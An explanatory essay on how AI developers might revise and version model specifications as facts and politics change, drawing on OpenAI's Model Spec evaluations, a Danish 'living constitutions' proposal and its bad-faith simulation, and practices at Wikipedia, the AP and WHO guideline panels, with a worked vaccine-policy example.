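A review is useful only if the developer can then change the rule without starting a new argument about who changed it and why. OpenAI described its procedure for revising the Model Spec in March 2026. Any employee can comment or propose a change, and a broad group from departments such as research, safety, policy and legal approves the final text. Dozens of people have written parts of it. OpenAI wants to revise the document as it learns, without making it "an unstable moving target". It compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which can't cover every case in advance and needs rulings to fill the gaps.

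Nothing in this procedure starts a review when an issue becomes partisan. Such a shift isn't among OpenAI's usual reasons for an update, so it gets attention only if somebody raises it. Writing the rules up to three months ahead of the models doesn't help, because OpenAI can plan for changes to its own products but not for political changes such as a new health secretary. OpenAI lists no revision of the Model Spec between December 18, 2025 and August 18, 2026. In those eight months, HHS cut the childhood vaccine schedule, a judge blocked the cut, and the President published his own list.

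A developer also needs a good changelog, a dated public record of what changed between versions and, ideally, why. OpenAI said in February 2025 that it would no longer publish a blog post for every update. Readers can compare versions in its public repository to see the edits, but not the reasons for them. According to the short notice of the October 2026 revision, reproduced in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, the update "adjusts some behavioral defaults," but the notice doesn't list them.

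Mowshowitz's main new criticism of that revision was that many of the added examples have obvious answers, so they don't show what OpenAI wants in difficult cases. This is a weakness for political rules, because an example about the flat Earth won't help a grader score an answer about school vaccine requirements.

### Grading old models against new rules

Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe how OpenAI tests whether its models follow the Model Spec. They identified 225 specific requirements in the text and, with help from models such as GPT-5, wrote 596 short conversations to test them. Each conversation has a rubric that briefly describes what counts as compliance. GPT-5 Thinking uses the Model Spec, the conversation and the rubric to score each answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7. The answer passes if the median score is 6 or 7.

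GPT-4o passed 72 percent of the tests, o3 80 percent and GPT-5 Thinking 89 percent, the highest score. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, which is a slight concern, although the researchers checked the rubrics against human judgments.

For anyone tracking a changing rule, the bigger difficulty is that older models are judged by newer rules, which Guo and Wolfe acknowledge accounts for part of the improvement. Suppose an old model passes 90 percent of the old test and 80 percent of the new one, and its successor passes 90 percent of the new one. Compliance rises by 10 points on the new test, even though each model follows the rules of its own time equally well. A developer can avoid this confusion by keeping the old test and publishing both models' results on both tests.

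The suite also has too few conversations to detect a change on one topic. It has fewer than three per requirement, and a model that reversed its answer in one conversation about vaccines would lose less than 0.2 points overall. Guo and Wolfe themselves call it a low-resolution view. A developer who wants to detect changes on a disputed subject needs a separate set of questions about it.

In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan, a researcher at the AI policy organization GovAI, argues that developers should publish such results regularly, both before and after release, and collect serious violations in one place. Chan also warns that companies that have to prove compliance may write vaguer rules, because those are harder to break. For example, almost any model could score 100 percent on a rule like "Discuss politics responsibly".

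### A document that keeps its disagreements

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) at the University of Southern Denmark give the most detailed proposal for revising a specification. They want the public to help revise a national AI model's specification repeatedly, using Denmark as their example. They say the text should have separate sections, so that people can change one without disturbing the rest. It should also give a source for each statement and make clear who wrote it and for whom.

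Citizens would propose provisions and dispute existing ones, and a committee with real authority would decide. The committee would give each provision one of these labels:

- **Settled:** the committee agreed on the text without serious objection.
- **Contested:** people still disagree in good faith after discussing it, so the document contains a primary text and at least one minority text, with a record of who proposed each and why.
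- **Underdetermined:** the committee deliberately left the matter for later, for instance because two countries' laws conflict.

The labels apply to rules, not to users' questions. If everyone on the committee agrees that the model should present both sides on school vaccine requirements, that rule is settled, even though the question it covers is contested.

A provision counts as contested only if the disagreement about it persists after informed discussion, comes from a group and not just scattered individuals, and concerns values rather than facts that evidence could settle. Whoever asks for the label has to show all three, which discourages people from using it to avoid hard decisions.

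The criteria also work fairly well on users' questions. "Do vaccines cause autism?" fails because it is factual, no matter how many people believe the answer is yes. "Should schools require the MMR vaccine?" meets all three criteria. In effect, the proposal applies an epistemic criterion to facts and something close to a political one to values.

The origin of COVID-19 doesn't fit any of Beltoft and colleagues' labels. It is a factual question, so it can't be labeled "contested", but nobody can honestly call any answer settled. "Underdetermined" comes closest, but they intend it for choices that the drafters postpone. A developer who borrowed the scheme would need another label, such as "unresolved", for facts that nobody knows.

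The minority texts are the most original part of the proposal. The committee that writes the primary text must also write these, because a careless draft could quietly defeat an argument while appearing to preserve it. Beltoft and colleagues compare them to judges' dissenting opinions, which later courts sometimes adopt. At each scheduled review, the committee can promote a minority text or decide that the disagreement is over. If a 2019 vaccine rule had included the minority text "Present the case for parental choice too", the developer would have had a replacement ready when the parties divided. Outsiders can also see when one group's view keeps ending up as the minority text, and ask why.

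Beltoft and colleagues leave open how a model should act on a contested provision. It might present the range of views, follow the primary text unless someone selects another, or refer the matter to a person. The drawback is that the people who train the model then make an important choice outside the public document.

They also conclude that Claude's current constitution is illegitimate. Anthropic's 2023 version drew on outside texts, including the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service, whereas the current one relies on Anthropic's own arguments and links its values closely together. Their conclusion seems too harsh, since citing Apple's terms of service gave the public no more say than a philosopher's argument does. But they are right that it is harder to correct one rule on vaccines in a document whose parts all depend on each other.

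### A simulation of bad faith

People can abuse an open process. Beltoft and colleagues tested theirs in a computer simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half developers and half randomly chosen citizens. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a provision, and 5 percent of all citizens review existing ones. Each provision has a hidden label, harmful or harmless. Honest committee members judge this correctly 85 percent of the time, while members acting in bad faith vote the wrong way 95 percent of the time. The committee can handle 20 items per round, and the rest wait.

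Bad-faith citizens can attack the process by proposing harmful provisions ("capture") or by flooding the committee with false claims that provisions are contested ("dilution"). A run passes if at least 90 percent of the provisions in the document are harmless, and the process counts as robust if at least 95 percent of 30 runs pass. By this standard, the process was robust to capture with up to 55 percent of citizens acting in bad faith, and to dilution with up to 80 percent.

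When 60 percent of citizens attempted capture, more than a quarter of the runs failed, even though the median run still produced a document that was 98 percent harmless. Dilution did harm by causing delays, leaving an average of 2,737 items in the queue across all the levels tested. Even with no bad-faith citizens, the committee ended with 465 items waiting, and only 77 percent of the harmless proposals got into the document.

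These results depend heavily on the assumption that every developer is honest. When at least three-quarters of citizens acted in bad faith, the median document was entirely harmless if developers held three-quarters of the seats, 58 percent harmless if they held half, and entirely harmful if they held a quarter. Beltoft and colleagues accept that extra seats for developers reduce citizens' power.

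On political subjects, though, a government or an owner would probably pressure the developers first. Under the simulation's voting probabilities, if all 25 developers acted in bad faith and all 25 citizens were honest, a harmful provision would get 25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes on average, and a harmless one would get 25 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.85 = 22.5. With 25 votes needed, the committee would usually adopt the harmful provision and reject the harmless one.

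The simulated attackers also act alone, whereas a political party can coordinate its supporters. The simulated committee always keeps the same members, so the simulation can't represent what Kennedy did when he replaced ACIP's members. Real rules, such as one about school vaccine requirements, have no hidden label showing whether they are harmful. The researchers haven't yet tried the process with real people or trained a model on its results. Still, their finding about the queue should apply to any developer with few reviewers and an open feedback form.

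### Fixed meanings and new applications

Lawyers have argued for decades about how an old text should govern new circumstances. Beltoft and colleagues rely on the legal scholar Lawrence Solum's account of the debate. Originalists hold that a constitution's meaning was fixed when people adopted it and binds everyone afterward. Living constitutionalists hold that constitutional law should respond to changing circumstances and values. Solum thinks the two positions can be compatible, because the text often leaves the result open. Interpreters have to fill the gap in these cases, which he calls the "construction zone".

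Even a fixed meaning can have new applications. In 2001 Antonin Scalia, the Supreme Court's best-known originalist, wrote the opinion that police generally need a warrant to scan a home with a thermal imager. No such device existed when the Fourth Amendment took effect in 1791, but Scalia considered its use a search.

A developer can read "reliable sources" in the same way. Suppose the developer meant sources that report evidence accurately. The CDC's page on autism met that description in 2024 and stopped meeting it in November 2025, so the model should stop relying on the page even though the rule is the same. If the phrase instead meant "the sources people trusted in 2024", the model would have to keep relying on the CDC. And if it meant whatever the authorities currently accept, every new administration could change which sources qualify. Because "reliable" allows all three readings,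 the developer has to write down which one is meant.

The legal comparison fails in one important way, because a constitution is much harder to change than a specification. Amending the American Constitution takes two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, and judges publish their reasons when they interpret it. A company can rewrite its specification in an afternoon, and graders interpret it thousands of times without publishing their reasons. The risk of changing a specification too much is therefore at least as great as the risk of changing it too little.

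### What editors and doctors do

Wikipedia's neutrality policy requires articles to cover significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable sources. The policy explicitly rules out using a view's popularity among the public or Wikipedia's editors to decide how much space it gets. OpenAI's phrase "level of acceptance" left open whether such popularity should count.

When a Wikipedia article is disputed, volunteers can add a warning banner, argue on a public discussion page and invite other editors to comment. Administrators can limit editing to experienced accounts. On especially bitter subjects, such as American politics, they have extra powers to sanction disruptive editors. The dispute changes who can edit and how carefully they must proceed, but the standard for the article stays the same. A public history normally records each edit, its date and the account that made it.

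Wikipedia is easier to criticize for its choice of sources. In 2017 its editors decided that the *Daily Mail* was generally too unreliable to cite. Larry Sanger, one of Wikipedia's founders, argues that such decisions shut out conservative outlets. A developer whose rule is to follow the evidence should expect the same complaint, because people who can't change the rule will argue about the sources.

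Associated Press editors update the *Stylebook*, which many American newsrooms follow, online throughout the year. In 2015 they advised journalists to stop calling people who reject mainstream climate science "skeptics" or "deniers". Scientists had complained that real skeptics follow the evidence, and people called "deniers" had complained that the word recalled Holocaust denial. The editors suggested "climate change doubters" or a plain description, but did not change how journalists should treat the science. A developer could likewise replace "misinformation" with "false claim" without changing which claims the model labels false.

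The AP has also lost some White House access for refusing a change. In January 2025 Trump renamed the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". The AP kept the old name and mentioned the new one, explaining that other countries don't have to recognize the change, but it accepted his renaming of Denali as Mount McKinley because the mountain is entirely within the United States. The White House then barred AP reporters from the Oval Office, and the AP sued. In June 2025 an appeals court let the White House keep them out of the Oval Office and other small spaces while the case continued. The AP's published reason explained both naming decisions, so it was hard to accuse the AP of simply opposing the President.

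Medicine's living guidelines are a closer model for factual questions. A panel revises them as new studies appear, instead of waiting years for the next edition. In November 2020, the WHO's panel on COVID-19 drugs advised against giving remdesivir to hospital patients. In April 2022, after a new trial, it suggested the drug for people with milder illness at high risk of hospitalization. The panel marks each recommendation as strong or conditional and rates the certainty of the evidence, which gives doctors some idea of how likely the advice is to change.

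Political disputes aren't a reason to revise the guideline. In December 2020 the panel strongly recommended against using hydroxychloroquine for COVID-19 because trials had found no meaningful benefit, even though Trump had promoted the drug and many of his supporters believed in it.

Living guidelines need money and staff. Australia's COVID-19 guideline was updated every week at first, but the updates stopped in 2023 when the funding ended. Readers can't tell an abandoned guideline from one that has needed no changes, so a developer should publish the date each entry was last reviewed as well as the date of the last change.

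### One vaccine entry in three versions

A developer could combine these practices by dividing each entry into four layers: a general principle for treating facts and policies, a record of which questions are settled and which are contested, the sources the model should rely on, and test prompts to check whether it does. The entry below is invented but based on real events.

| Layer | Version 1, January 2020 | Version 2, January 2021 | Version 3, December 2025 |
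|---|---|---|---|
| Principle | Answer factual questions from the evidence; describe the main positions on policy | Same | Same |
| Topic status | Childhood vaccination: settled | MMR and autism: settled. School requirements: contested | Same |
| Sources | The CDC's current advice | Same | Large studies and research reviews from several countries; official advice only with its date and the name of the body that gave it |
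| Test prompts | "Does MMR cause autism?" (No.) "Should schools require it?" (Yes.) | First answer: same. Second answer: both positions | Same, plus "The CDC says studies haven't ruled out a link. Is that true?" |
| Reason for change | First version | Version 1 treated a policy as a fact; the evidence on safety is the same | The CDC changed its page without new research |

Version 1 contradicts itself. Its principle is to describe the positions on policy, but its topic status makes school requirements, which are a policy question, part of a settled subject. The contradiction is easy to see when the principle and the topic status are written separately, and much harder to see when a single paragraph mixes them.

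By the end of 2020, legislators had divided and the parties' language had diverged, which would have opened a review under the illustrative trigger. The dispute prompts the review, but the developer doesn't cite it in the changelog as the reason for the change. Version 2 treats school requirements as contested because they were always a policy question. If the developer had given the reason as "Republicans now object", the next party to object to a fact could have demanded the same treatment.

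The developer then runs the old tests on the model trained on version 2. The answer about autism should stay the same, and the answer about school requirements should change, as predicted in the changelog. Any other difference comes from a mistake in either the edit or the training.

The developer should also run the tests every month, even when the specification hasn't changed. When the CDC rewrote its page in November 2025, a model with web search that followed version 2 might have started to fail the autism test, which it had always passed before. Since neither the specification nor the model had changed, the fault would have been in the sources, so version 3 corrects only that layer.

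The new prompt in version 3 is slightly awkward to answer because the CDC did write this, and it is true in the narrow sense that no study can rule out an effect of every size. The model should say so, then explain that large studies have found no link and that the agency had no new evidence for its change.

Version 3 would have needed no edits in 2026. A model following it could look up the new federal schedule, the court ruling and Trump's list, report who had issued each one and when, and give the same answer on autism throughout. The developer should also record what evidence would reopen the settled part, such as a large, well-designed study that found a higher risk and a second team that confirmed it.

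Writing a separate entry for every topic takes work. Covering 100 topics with four test prompts each would require 400 prompts, about two-thirds as many as OpenAI uses for its whole Model Spec. It makes sense to write separate entries only for questions that models have answered badly or that people actively dispute, and to apply the general principle to the rest.

### Who can start a change, and who can stop one

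Starting a review should be easy, even though changing a rule should be hard. OpenAI lets any employee propose a change, and Beltoft and colleagues would let any participant do so. Outsiders should also be able to propose changes if they supply evidence, such as a legislative vote, a survey or a bad answer from the model. The developer should treat 50,000 copies of the same complaint as one request, or an organized campaign could fill the queue, as the attackers did in the simulation.

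A developer can ask the public for its views without giving it any power over the rules. In its consultation on model behavior, OpenAI asked participants to explain their rankings, but the company decided what to do with the results. Beltoft and colleagues cite the planner Sherry Arnstein, who in 1969 classed consultation without any duty to act on it as "tokenism". They don't consider such consultation worthless, and they admit that much of the citizen input in their own plan is of this type. They want developers to be honest about which kind of participation they offer.

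A developer also has to protect the rules from pressure by governments and its own owners. Each changelog entry could name any official, party, investor or owner who asked for the change. A team that didn't draft the change and doesn't handle government relations could check whether the reason for it would still hold if the parties' names were switched. Waiting 30 days between publishing a change and training on it would give outsiders time to object, and would make the specification less useful to a politician who wants a different answer quickly.

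Chan suggests naming an employee responsible for keeping models in line with the specification, and telling staff when they can report serious violations to outsiders. Developers could also use hardware-signed attestation, in which the computer that runs the model produces a kind of tamper-proof receipt. Outsiders could use it to confirm that the system prompt in use is the published one. Chan notes that xAI's risk framework of August 2025 described no measures against unauthorized changes to the system prompt, although the company had already blamed two incidents that year on such changes.

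Readers can also look for a pattern over time. If each change of status were equally likely to suit either party, the chance of eight in a row suiting the party in power would be 1 in 256. Such a run wouldn't prove pressure, since one party may have disputed more questions during those years, but it would be a good reason to examine the eight explanations closely.

None of these measures can stop an owner who is determined to ignore them. Musk can order a change at xAI, but no one person can do that at the AP, which belongs to its member news organizations, or at Wikipedia, where volunteers write the articles rather than the foundation that runs the site. Publishing the rules at least makes such an order more embarrassing, and because the Model Spec is in the public domain, anyone can keep copies that OpenAI can't quietly alter.

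### Emergency edits

Some changes are too urgent for committee review. In a political emergency, for example, a chatbot might give the wrong voting deadline the day before an election. The safest emergency edit is to restore an earlier version, since the company has already tested that version. OpenAI did this in June 2025, when it withdrew an update to its o4-mini model less than a week after release because automated monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

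Fast edits are the easiest way to avoid scrutiny, so a developer could allow them to restore an earlier version or correct a fact, but not to change a question from settled to contested. It could publish each edit within a day and let it expire after 30 days unless the usual reviewers approve it. If a president disputed an election result overnight, staff could immediately add the claim and the official response to the model's information, but they could not tell the model to stop naming the winner.

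Even a small edit needs a full set of tests. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI reduced the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on answers at two settings and accidentally reduced it at a third, which it didn't restore until February 4. The accident wasn't political, but a quick change to a system prompt could similarly affect an answer that nobody had thought to check.

### Differences between countries

The layers also help when users live in different countries. The answer to whether MMR causes autism is the same everywhere, so that part of the entry should be identical for every user. The law and the positions people take vary by country. Germany, for example, has required measles vaccination for schoolchildren since 2020, while Denmark doesn't require it.

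A developer can leave these details to the model, which would look up the local law and debate. Beltoft and colleagues recommend something similar for conflicting laws. They would mark the provision as underdetermined, require the model to act lawfully wherever it operates, and settle the rest once the model's location is known. If the model doesn't know where the user lives, it can ask or say which country its answer describes.

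Their solution is less attractive when the law itself requires a false answer. If a government bans accurate accounts of a massacre, a model can't both obey the law and follow the evidence. The developer can decline to offer the model in that country or have it tell users that the law prevents it from answering, but having it repeat the official account as fact would mean lying to them.

### Models that nobody can update

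In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b as open-weight models, so anyone can download their parameters and run them independently. OpenAI can publish better versions, but it can't change or recall the copies people already have. Both models came out before the CDC rewrote its autism page and HHS changed the vaccine schedule. If someone runs one in 2030 without web search, it will still describe American vaccine policy as it stood in 2025 or earlier.

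An open-weight model is therefore a fixed-date reference, like Colorado's insurance law, except that its date isn't obvious. The developer should publish the specification version it used and the date when the model's information ends, and train the model to mention that date when asked about current policy. The developer can also offer a recommended system prompt with later corrections, although the people who run the model may not use it.

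Rules for models that the developer can't update should depend as little as possible on lists of topics and named authorities. "Follow the CDC" will stop working if the agency changes, whereas "Distinguish what studies found from what an agency recommends" will probably still work. One advantage of these models is that a government or an owner who wants a more convenient answer about the 2020 election can't change the copies already on other people's computers, though anyone who has a copy can retrain it to give whatever answer they like.
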